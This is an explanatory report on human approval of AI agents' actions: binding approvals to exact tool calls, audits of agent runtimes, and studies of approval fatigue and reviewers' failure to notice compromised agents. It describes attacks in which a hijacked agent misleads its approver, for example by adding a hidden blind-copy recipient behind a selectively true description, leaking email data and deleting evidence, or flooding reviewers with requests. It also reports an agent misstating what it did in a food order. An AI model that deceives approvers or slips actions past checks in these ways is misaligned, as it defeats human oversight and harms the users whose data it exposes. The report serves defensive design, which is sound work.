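Some tasks require the agent to do what an untrusted document says. Several banking tasks in AgentDojo ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks these tasks by design, because letting a file determine a payment would also allow it to cause a fraudulent one.

Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right actions depend on what the agent reads. They did in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. FIDES can handle the ones where a yes or no, or a choice from a short list, is enough to determine the next step. An agent needs more than that to act on a plumber's email that asks the office to warn two flats about a water shut-off, order a part and move an appointment.

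The letting office can still have the assistant draft the messages and let the manager decide whether to send them. When the monitor can't classify an action, Hossain and colleagues suggest asking a person instead of blocking the action, and telling that person exactly which evidence is missing.

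## What must an approval request show, and what must it bind?

When the rules don't settle whether an action is allowed, the gateway can send it to a person for approval. The person's answer is useful only if the request describes the action correctly and the gateway then runs that action and nothing else. Suppose the letting office's assistant asks to delete 300 old messages and the property manager agrees. If the assistant wrote the request itself, the "old messages" might include last week's deposit statements, and if the approval covers deletion in general, the assistant could go on to delete 3,000 messages.

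*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect against this. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. The second condition is called approval binding.

The first condition comes from two-factor authentication, where a login needs, for example, a password and a code from a phone. The code adds security only if someone who steals the password can't get the code in the same way, such as through a fake login page that asks for both. Similarly, a "reply yes to continue" prompt in the agent's own chat adds little security, because the agent writes the question and anyone who can post in the chat can answer it. Kodathala and colleagues cite a red-team study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset.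 The person who had requested the reset gave both confirmations and wasn't the agent's owner.

Most agent products have an approval step, but Kodathala and colleagues argue that most of these steps fail one of the two conditions.

| Approval | Why it falls short |
|---|---|
| A "yes" in the agent's chat | The agent can reach the channel that carries the answer |
| A prompt on the user's phone, with text by the agent | The user approves a description, which may not match the action |
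| A one-time code | The code doesn't identify the action it approves |
| Approval of a whole run or session | It also covers actions the user hasn't seen |

### The precedent in payment rules

Banks in the European Union already have to bind approvals to payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires them to tell the payer the amount and the payee, and to generate an authentication code specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code. If a landlord approves €1,150 to a former tenant, the code can't authorize €11,500 or a payment to someone else. The bank may accept each code only once, and must protect the information on the payer's screen against tampering.

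For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the listed payees. Approval for a bulk email could work the same way, with one decision covering a fixed list of recipients.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) leaves banks some freedom over the details. According to the EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, the regulation doesn't specify how to identify the payee, and the code can include part of the account number or none of it, provided the bank meets the requirements in some other way. In another answer, the EBA says the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code.

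A payee's name doesn't reliably identify the account being paid. Kodathala and colleagues found that in AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, the user's signature covers the merchant's identifier, but the sample display shows a name the merchant chose, so two different payees can look the same. Banks have a separate safeguard. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that euro-area providers have had to offer a check of the payee's name on euro transfers since October 2025. It also reports that the EU is close to adopting new payment rules, most of which won't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

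The payee and amount matter most in a payment, whereas an email can do harm through its recipients, text or attachments. Kodathala and colleagues tested approval cards for payments using a simulated approver with assumed error rates. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time when the card showed only the payee and amount, and 6% when it showed every argument.

### A sound approval, step by step

To test their conditions, Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up). It handles an approval as follows.

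1. The agent sends a tool call, and the gateway puts the whole call into a standard form, for example by replacing shortened file paths with full ones. The result lists the tool, the kind of effect, every argument and every recipient or other target. It leaves out the agent's explanation of the call.
2. The gateway computes a digest of this standard form, which is a short fingerprint of the data. Changing even one character produces a different digest.
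3. The gateway stores the call and draws a card from it. The agent receives only an identifier for the pending request, and never handles the card.
4. The user opens the card on her phone and approves it with a passkey, a cryptographic key that the phone holds. The phone signs the digest together with the identifier and a random number that the gateway uses only once.
5. The agent comes back with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the call it stored. If the agent sends different arguments this time, the gateway refuses and runs nothing.
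6. The gateway keeps the signed approval and adds each step to a log that reveals later changes. Anyone with the user's public key can verify the signature.

The standard form has to identify the actual objects, since the objects that match a description can change between approval and execution. If the manager approves "delete everything older than a year" on Monday and the gateway acts on Tuesday, it will also delete messages that passed the one-year limit in between. The gateway should turn the phrase into a fixed list of messages before it asks her for approval. ASU similarly resolves each file path to the file it leads to.

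In the scripted tests, ASU's binding blocked every attempt at four kinds of attack that changed or reused a call after the approver had agreed to it. The same attacks always succeeded when the approval covered only a run or session. Binding adds negligible computing time, about 3.5 milliseconds to return a request and 3.4 to verify an approval.

ASU's card lists every recipient in its title, so a blind copy is as prominent as the main address. It makes invisible characters visible. It shortens very long values, but warns the user and lets her expand them. The agent chooses the names of some arguments, so the card keeps those names separate from its own labels. The agent's explanation appears at the bottom, collapsed and marked as untrusted.

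*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a similar card for agents that use a web browser. The browser draws it in its own interface, where the web page can't alter or cover it, and "Deny" is the most prominent button. The card also shows where the action's details came from, so a user who never named a recipient can see that the address came from the page. Hossain and colleagues also want the request to restate what the user originally asked for, so that the reviewer can compare the action with it.

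Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to check ASU's design. The proof that only approved actions run depends on three assumptions:

- The reviewer decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner can register the first passkey.
- The approval page shows the same action that the phone signs. The phone can't guarantee this because it doesn't display what it is signing.

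When they removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The first is about human behaviour, so no software can guarantee it.

A user who gets the same request every week may want to approve future ones in advance. ASU lets her tick "allow similar", and the gateway then builds a standing permission from the call she approved. Recipients and accounts stay fixed, but an amount can vary up to a cap and some text up to a length limit. The permission has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses.

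Standing permissions make a single decision more consequential. In a simulated attack that tried to extend a standing permission to a new recipient, the attack succeeded against a careless approver 70% of the time with an "allow similar" option and 30% without it. With a more attentive approver, the option reduced attack success from 20% to zero. Even a well-built email permission, like a recipient allowlist, doesn't restrict what the message says.

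Under the payment regulation, a payer must authenticate fully to create or change a list of trusted payees, and the bank may then skip full authentication for payments to them. The letting office could likewise treat its recipient allowlist as a standing permission and require a separate bound approval for each new entry.

### An email with a second recipient

To show why a trusted card is needed, Kodathala and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to email a report to her boss. The compromised agent prepares the email but adds a second address as a blind copy. It describes the action as sending the report to the boss with the subject "Weekly report", which is true but omits the second recipient.

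The researchers showed the request to 15 language models acting as approvers, along with what the user had asked for. All 15 approved when they saw the agent's description, but all 15 refused when they saw a card that the gateway had built from the call, even though the card also included the agent's description in its untrusted section. One model approved the first version because the action "matches the user's request exactly", then refused the second because the user had never asked for the extra recipient.

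Binding alone wouldn't have helped here. The approvers accepted the call based on an incomplete description of it, and the gateway would have run exactly that call, including the blind copy.

The researchers also replayed 609 combinations of user tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. In each one, the agent claimed to be doing what the user wanted while it requested something else. A simulated approver compared either the agent's description or the trusted card with the user's task. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time with the description and 3% with the card. The successes with the card all came from actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

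These figures assume that the approver reads the card. A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, so attacks succeeded 54% of the time with or without the trusted card. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. A builder who doesn't know how reviewers will behave could therefore leave the explanation out, but reviewers would then have to work out for themselves why the agent requested the action.

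### Language models as approvers

Some agent products already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models from 9 vendors 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them, such as an email the user had asked the agent to send to two recipients.

| | Agent's description | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 30% | 98% |
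| Harmless near misses refused | 0% | 16% |

Every model refused more harmful requests with the card. The worst model refused 90% of them with the card, whereas the best refused only 52% when judging from the agent's description. Including the agent's explanation on the card made almost no difference for these models.

The card was least effective when the agent had replaced a requested value with a plausible one, such as an account number with two digits swapped. The models caught 88% of these cases. A card shows which account will receive the money but not whether it is the right one, so the gateway should also compare the account number with the office's own records.

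The models wrongly refused 103 harmless requests, 88 of them because the test used placeholder text instead of real message bodies. Without those 88, the rate of wrong refusals would have been about 2%.

The difference matters because most real requests are harmless. If an agent made 1,000 requests and two were harmful, a 16% rate would mean about 160 wrong refusals, and a 2% rate about 20. Both numbers are probably too high, because ordinary requests should be wrongly refused less often than near misses. But a person would still have to sort the real attacks from the false alarms.

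The catch rate of 98% also comes from a small set of requests that the researchers wrote in advance. An attacker who could test messages against the approving model might get more of them past it. The model also reads the email body on the card, which may contain instructions from the attacker.

### What ten agent runtimes bind

Many builders get their approval step from a runtime, the software that passes calls between a model and its tools. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, testing nine and only reading the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Some runtimes had more than one approval mechanism and one had none. Of the eight mechanisms whose binding they could measure, three passed, one partly passed and four failed.

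| Approval mechanism | Runs only what was approved | Works only once | Limits floods of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Partly | No |
| AutoGen, code approval | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| MCP Python SDK | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| Google ADK | Partly | Partly | No |
| LangGraph | No | Partly | No |
| Agno | No | Partly | No |
| Pydantic AI | No | Partly | No |
| CrewAI, check before a tool call | No (low severity) | Yes | Not tested |

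In the mechanisms that failed on binding, the arguments could change between approval and execution. In the five that only partly ensured single use, an approval could take effect twice if the run returned to an earlier saved state, which could, for example, result in paying twice.

A reviewer who faces a stream of requests may eventually approve a bad one. The researchers tested seven mechanisms for this kind of flooding, and none limited the number of requests. The seventh, which is not in the table, was AutoGen's general feature for human input. In five runtimes, a single model turn produced 20 pending approvals.

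An approval can pass the binding test and still be unsound. The MCP kit keeps the arguments on the server, so they can't change, but its basic prompt displays whatever text the server supplies, and the researchers produced identical prompts for two payments with different amounts and accounts. In most of the runtimes, the approval code runs in the same process as the agent, which fails the first of the two conditions by design. The researchers left this failure out of their counts because it follows from their definitions and isn't a test result.

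The audit covered the approval features that these runtimes document. It didn't cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, and new versions of the audited runtimes may behave differently. Builders can also add features that the runtimes lack. For example, a gateway that stores the approved call and runs only that copy doesn't depend on the runtime's own binding.

Among approval designs by other developers, Kodathala and colleagues found Microsoft's the strongest. Its digest covers the whole action, each approval works only once, and a language model's answer can't count as human approval. It leaves any limit on the number of requests to the surrounding software.

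### Does the approval need a second device?

ASU sends its card to the user's phone, but this had no measurable benefit. A trusted prompt on the agent's own machine gave the same results in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in every AgentDojo comparison. The other three differed only because the version without a phone had no "allow similar" option.

However, the experiments couldn't have shown a benefit from using a phone, because the simulated attacker never took control of the machine's display. A phone should help if the agent can reach the screen where the prompt appears. An assistant that runs on a company's servers and can access only the mailbox can't click a button on the manager's desktop, so a prompt there may be enough. An agent running on the manager's own computer, such as OpenClaw, might be able to click it. The phone also provides a signature that other people can check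 later.

The evidence for the rest of ASU is also limited. It comes from a preprint by researchers at a company, SportsVision AI, who built the system they were testing. Every approver was either a language model or a simulation with assumed error rates, and no people took part. The lack of human approvers matters little for the results on binding, because the gateway checks the digest whoever approves. But the results on the card can't show how often a person would notice the second recipient.

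ASU's protection against floods was also only partial. ASU allows one pending request per session and three per user, and it locks out an agent after three refusals. In the simulations, these limits reduced the success rate of flooding from 100% to between 45% and 60%.

### Recording what the reviewer saw

A signed digest identifies the action the manager approved, but not the information she based her decision on. If she approves a deposit payment of £1,150 and the tenant was owed £950, the office may want to know whether the deposit record was wrong or she overlooked the difference.

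*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing that evidence with the approval. In its main example, a coding agent opens a pull request, and a reviewer looks at the changed code, the test results and the logs before approving the merge. The proposed system saves the material reviewed, the reviewer's identity and the version of the policy in force in a ledger that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. An ordinary log might record only that the reviewer approved the merge.

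The system also uses the ledger to decide whether an action can go ahead. Just before an irreversible step, a component called the commit adapter checks four conditions:

- The workflow passed through the approval that this route requires.
- The approval was given under the policy version and ledger state that the system fixed at the start.
- The item about to go out is the one that the reviewer approved.
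- If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, the conditions for doing so hold.

If any check fails, the adapter blocks the action.

The third condition allows for editing. If the reviewer changes something, the record covers the original, her edit and the result, and the adapter releases only the result. This would suit forced drafting, because the manager's corrected version would be the one approved, and any later change would invalidate the approval.

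As with forced drafting on Gmail, the agent must not hold the credential for the final action. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials, so an agent could merge the code without going through the adapter. The ledger also needs protection, because at the letting office it would fill up with tenants' emails and bank details, which the assistant shouldn't be able to read freely.

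The evidence so far comes from reconstructed records rather than a system in use. The component that checks for missing approvals made no errors on 999 artificial workflows. The researchers also converted 271,035 public records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions into their format. Wherever a record included the reviewed item, they could reproduce that item exactly. But the public records lacked proof of the reviewers' authority, and the researchers didn't compare their design with an existing approval system.

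They also used the records to test when a system could safely skip a review. Reusing earlier decisions for matching cases would have avoided 0.9% of the code reviews and 72% of the reviews of writing suggestions. In about 38% of those avoided writing reviews, though, the reused decision differed from the person's actual decision. The system matched suggestions by the preceding text and the prompt template, which evidently left out something that mattered to the writers.

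An automatic rule for translations did worse. It skipped review for short passages from low-risk sources that passed checks on terminology and structure. This avoided another 8.2% of reviews, but the recorded human decision differed from the rule's in about 63% of those cases. Because the ledger records which rule made each decision, the researchers could trace the extra disagreements to this rule. In a sample of disagreements they could classify by keyword, people had mostly smoothed awkward phrasing or changed word order, neither of which the rule checked.

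## How well do reviewers catch bad drafts and requests?

The letting office's cost calculation relies on the assumption that the property manager misses only 10% of the drafts that would leak data to an outsider. Experiments on people who check agents' work suggest that the miss rate is probably higher and depends heavily on what the reviewer sees and how often something is wrong.

### Four versions of an approval request

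Hossain and colleagues, who built the monitor for cumulative violations, also tested how well people judge requests when they can see the monitor's records. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval interfaces. After two practice trials, each volunteer decided on 12 requests from an agent, which made 960 decisions. Six of the 12 requests were harmless and six broke the limits the user had set. The requests involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of a task of up to 12 steps.

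The conventional prompt gave only a short description of the action. The second interface added the exact arguments, such as the recipient. The third also showed what the user had originally authorised and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

The fourth interface showed the same facts as the third, but it connected them and displayed the consequence just above the buttons. In the auditor example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it. It didn't label this a violation, so the volunteer had to compare it with the user's restriction, which appeared word for word at the top.

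The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful requests that the volunteers approved.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| User's limits and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
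| Consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A volunteer who saw only that the agent wanted to send a report to the auditor couldn't have known about the raw rows, however carefully they read. The 55% rate reflects a bad prompt at least as much as careless reviewers. But people also missed violations that were visible in the request, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient. Even with the fourth interface, they approved 7 of 40 such requests.

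Stating the consequence may have helped, but this is much less certain. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence stated. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With 20 people per interface, a few unusually careful volunteers could produce a gap of this size. Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance, and they call it exploratory. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, each group approved 7 of 30, so one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

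The better interfaces also had drawbacks. The median decision took about twice as long with the fourth interface as with the conventional prompt, and volunteers rated the work considerably more demanding. They approved 103 of 120 harmless requests, down from 110. In this sample that was a worthwhile tradeoff, because they also approved 37 fewer harmful requests.

If the letting office's manager missed 24.2% of exfiltration drafts, relying on drafts alone would cost the office about £16,700 a year instead of £11,000, while combining drafts with an allowlist would cost about £11,700. At a miss rate of 55%, the costs would be £29,000 and about £12,300. The volunteers weren't reviewing tenants' mail, so their rates are only a rough guide.

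### When bad requests are rare

Half of the requests in the study were harmful, but the share would probably be far smaller in an office. Suppose that one request in 100 is harmful and reviewers perform as well as they did in the study. Out of 1,000 requests, reviewers with the fourth interface would stop about three more harmful ones than reviewers with the conventional prompt. They would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and spend nearly five more hours reviewing. The extra refusals and time are worthwhile if a missed request could leak every tenant's bank details, but probably not if the worst outcome is a badly worded reminder.

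Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of bad requests when these are rare than when they make up half of the total. Someone who has approved 200 harmless requests in a row has learned to see checking as a waste of time.

People respond less to something that keeps recurring, which psychologists call habituation. Software caused it long before AI agents existed. *Trained to Accept?*, a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, studied it in the dialogs that ask computer users for consent. Hossain and colleagues summarise the finding as heuristic acceptance, meaning that when a dialog resembles familiar boilerplate, people accept it by rule of thumb instead of evaluating it. An approval request that looks the same every time encourages the same response. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in the company's coding agent as approval fatigue, in which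 people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic later tested whether reviewers catch a single bad request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task with regular prompts for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

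The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but it may also have another cause. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly.

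Even so, the gap between the two studies is large. Anthropic's testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands, while Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 55% of harmful requests with the worst interface. Rarity may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that reviewing was the volunteers' only job, whereas the prompts interrupted the testers' coding.

If a property manager sets aside 20 minutes after lunch to go through the Drafts folder, reviewing is her task for that time, whereas an approval request that pops up while she is on the phone to a tenant is an obstacle to what she is already doing. Forced drafting makes it easier to set aside time for review because drafts can wait, but she has to choose to work that way.

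### Do people notice a compromised agent?

Reviewers can also fail because they trust the agent. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. People with this bias may miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or follow the system's advice despite evidence against it. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 article *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* linked this bias to complacency and explained both in terms of attention. People have limited attention, and when a system usually works, they have a reason to focus on other things.

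In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has taken over their agent. Each of the 303 participants did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, getting a medical report written or answering email. The researchers had compromised the agents, and the instructions encouraged participants to concentrate on the work. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

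Every participant got one of three warnings. Only 8.6% of those given a single notice at the start noticed something. The rate was 20.0% with a small reminder beside every answer from the agent, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted participants when the output was suspicious and required them to acknowledge it. The overall rate was 14.1%, but the paper's abstract gives only the 8.6%, which makes the result look worse than it was. Few of those who noticed something could say what it was, and only 2.7% of the single-notice group identified the attack correctly.

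In the email task, a malicious message made the agent reply with private information and then delete the evidence. Of the participants with the single notice, 9.3% detected the attack, compared with 15% of those with the alert. The alert helped far more in a task about cover letters, where the rate rose from 6.3% to 40%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. Anyone can see that a letter looks wrong, but finding out whether an email is genuine takes work, even after an alert.

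These results for single tasks are shaky. The paper's text describes three groups of about 100 people, but its tables list 183, 60 and 60. If the tables are right, about 20 people did the email task with the alert, so 15% of them is three people. The agent in that task also sent its reply without asking, so the result doesn't show how many people would have caught the leak in a draft. The study does show that someone busy with a task can't be expected to notice an attack unprompted.

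The study also gives an office little help in choosing a reviewer. About three quarters of participants were confident they could spot problems with AI, but they noticed attacks no more often than the others. Participants with technical expertise did slightly worse than the rest under all three warnings, which Li and colleagues call the expert's paradox. The differences are too small to show that expertise makes people worse at noticing attacks, but it didn't visibly help them.

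Some participants trusted the agent more because of the warnings. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". This was a particular problem among people who had missed the attack. An approval step could have the same effect if reviewers see it as proof that someone else has thought about safety, when that is their job.

Li and colleagues also describe a habit of checking the first few items and trusting the rest. A manager who opens 3 of 40 inspection notices to tenants, finds them correct and sends all 40 will miss a wrong date in any of the other 37.

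### Faster checking and false confidence

A better display of an agent's work should make checking easier, but it can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a running record of its steps.

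In the first study, people used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause was that the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. This happened to six participants, and only three noticed. In another task, the agent reported that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed the report, but the basket contained two.

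The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. With a flowchart of its steps, people rejected 39% of the wrong answers, while with a checklist of what a correct answer required, they rejected 65%. Each design was tested on different questions, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But participants' comments suggest that the flowchart did worse because it shows the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process, but an agent can follow sensible steps and still copy the wrong number.

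For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the assumptions the agent had made, and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the new interface and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
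| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new interface, but their overall accuracy barely changed. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. The study was small, so all three comparisons are uncertain. The interval for the time saved includes the possibility of no effect, and the interval for false confidence only just excludes it.

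Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had made the checklist from the agent's own record, so the interface showed a tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met. Hossain and colleagues' fourth interface used an independent record of the agent's calls, and volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy better with it than with the log. This result supports keeping the agent's claims out of the evidence reviewers see. But neither study tested what happens when the independent record is wrong, and Hossain and colleagues say this needs to be tested next.

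Effort doesn't guarantee a good check either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an agent whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied a lot. An office could similarly misjudge its manager's reviews if it measured only how many drafts she opened or how long she spent on them. She might read every word of a deposit letter and never compare the amount with the tenant's record.

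### What approval rates in real use show

Outside experiments, companies mostly know how often people approve requests, but not how often they should have approved them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier article. The company thinks a rate this high suggests many people approve by reflex, although it also says most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

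When harmful commands are rare, the approval rate is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch them. If one command in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of prompts and a person who never reads them approves 100%. Users who approve 97% could be refusing every harmful command and some harmless ones, or refusing only harmless ones for unrelated reasons. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which commands were harmful, so the experiment with planted commands is much more informative about reviewers than the usage data.

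An office could do the same on a small scale by planting test drafts, such as one that blind-copies a stranger, and having the gateway block any that the manager tries to send. But the estimate would be rough. If she missed 4 of 20 planted drafts, her true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so the same people don't accept everything. A plan is easier to judge than a line of code, and users see it when changing direction still takes little work. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't prove that they check plans more carefully for danger.

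The number of users who get rid of the prompts is better evidence of fatigue. As of June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. Some of these users may be working in an isolated environment where little can go wrong, but none of them can catch a bad command if no prompt appears.

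Experienced users seem to replace approval with supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions when they were new, and in more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of work steps they interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Similarly, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking. Stepping in after a mistake can work for code that a programmer can restore, but not for an email that has already been sent.

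For email, the closest usage data comes from Superhuman, whose app can write replies before the user has opened the incoming message. According to a newsletter article, *The Agentic Mailroom*, co-founder Rahul Vohra said that users in the trial period sent 40% of these drafts within a day, and 60% of those without editing them. So they sent 24% of all drafts unchanged and 16% after changes. The remaining 60% stayed unsent for at least a day, though many may have been replies to messages that didn't need one.

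These figures also don't show how carefully users read the drafts. Many work emails only confirm a time or redirect a request, and a good draft of one needs no changes. The article also describes a draft that agreed to a meeting after midnight. Its user could spot that error immediately, whereas a wrong deposit amount looks just like a correct one. Superhuman would have to report how many of the unedited messages contained mistakes for anyone to judge the users' care.

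### Editing a draft or clicking "approve"

None of these studies directly compares editing drafts with approving requests. A good test would give two groups of reviewers the same messages with the same planted errors. One group could edit the messages as drafts, while the other could only approve or refuse them as requests. The researchers would need to keep the errors rare and count how many reached a recipient.

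Until someone does this, there are reasons to expect drafts to work better than approval requests for some errors. A reviewer can fix a small mistake in a draft but can only accept or reject an approval request. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, four of the 12 participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. Editing is also evidence of reading. Superhuman's users changed 40% of the drafts they sent, so they must have read at least part of those drafts, whereas a click on "approve" doesn't show that the reviewer read any of the request.

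However, editing may draw attention mainly to the wording, as it seems to have done in Bindschaedler and colleagues' translation records. A manager who has just improved the opening of a letter may feel she has checked it, although she never looked at the blind-copy field. Editing will probably help most with tone and facts she knows, and least with hidden recipients, links and attachments. An approval card that lists every recipient in its title could work better for those. A letting office could use both, so that the manager edits the text as a draft and briefly confirms the recipients when she presses send.

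### What a reviewer needs

Many of the failures in these studies occur because the reviewer lacks something she needs to make a good decision.

- She needs to see every recipient, with new ones marked, because people approve some forbidden transfers even when the destination is in front of them.
- She needs the source of each important fact. If a letter promises £1,150, the deposit record should appear beside it, taken directly from the office's database. The agent's statement that it checked the record isn't a substitute, as the food order shows.
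- She needs the user's original limits in the user's own words. The person who reviews a request may not be the one who gave the instruction, and even the one who did may have forgotten the restriction by the time the agent has finished 12 steps.
- She needs enough time. At 33 seconds each, 12 drafts a day take less than seven minutes. Anthropic says that permission prompts can require hundreds of decisions a day, and 200 at that speed would take nearly two hours. If nobody can spare the time, the office has to send fewer actions for review, because asking people to be more careful won't create it.
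- She needs the authority to refuse. Volunteers in an experiment lose nothing by saying no. A temporary worker whose instructions are to empty the Drafts folder by five o'clock may not feel free to hold back a letter that looks odd, especially if the manager is away. The office should let her leave a doubtful draft unsent, and tell her who will decide on it.

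## When should an agent have to ask, and where do current products draw the line?

The property manager can't check everything the letting office's assistant does, so the office has to decide which actions are worth her time. Asking her makes sense when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the time it takes.

### A rule for when to ask

Suppose an action has probability p of being wrong, a wrong action costs the office L, and a reviewer catches a wrong action with probability r. If the gateway runs the action without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks first, the office pays the cost of asking, c, and still loses L whenever the reviewer misses a wrong action.

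```
expected cost without asking:  p × L
expected cost with asking:     c + p × (1 − r) × L

ask when:                      p × r × L > c
```

L should cover only the loss that asking can prevent. If the assistant wrongly moves a message to the trash, the manager can usually restore it, so L is small even if the message was important. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, found that software practitioners also care about being able to undo an action and to work out afterwards what happened. The downside of asking, c, includes the reviewer's time, any delay, and the good actions she refuses by mistake.

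The table applies the rule to two messages, using invented numbers. One tells a tenant when the boiler inspection is, and the other contains bank details. The loss from sending the second is large because a hijacked assistant could put every tenant's bank details in it.

| | Inspection date | Bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the message is wrong (p) | 1 in 200 | 1 in 500 |
| Chance the reviewer catches it (r) | 75% | 75% |
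| Loss avoided (L) | £60 | £20,000 |
| Expected benefit of asking (p × r × L) | 23p | £30 |
| Cost of asking (c) | 50p | 50p |
| Asking pays if more than this share is wrong | 1 in 90 | 1 in 30,000 |

The manager should review the message with bank details but not the one about the inspection. Nobody knows p, the share of bad messages she would catch, especially for attacks, but a rough estimate is enough here. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Even if she caught bad messages at only that rate, reviewing the bank details would still be worth over £5 a message.

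### How extra requests lower the catch rate

The rule treats each request separately, but a reviewer who gets many harmless requests may develop approval fatigue and check every request less carefully.

Suppose the assistant writes 12 messages a day, two with bank details and ten routine. If the manager reviews only the two, she prevents £60 of expected loss a day, and her time costs £1. If she reviews all 12 and her catch rate falls from 75% to 70%, she prevents less loss, about £58, and her time costs £6.

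The cost of a request should therefore include its effect on the others:

```
ask when:  p × r × L > c + (fall in r from this request)
                           × (expected loss in all other requests)
```

A request that looks worthwhile by itself can fail this test if the same person also reviews much more dangerous actions. An office with two reviewers could have one of them review only the messages with bank details.

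### When to check during a longer task

Some tasks have many steps before the agent sends anything out, and a mistake in an early step can spoil the later ones. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 35% of the time. A person who checks only at the end often has to search for the error and wait while the agent redoes the work. Checking after every step avoids this but takes almost as much attention as doing the task by hand.

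*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, calculates where to put the checks. The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents. Most of them checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited for it to redo the rest.

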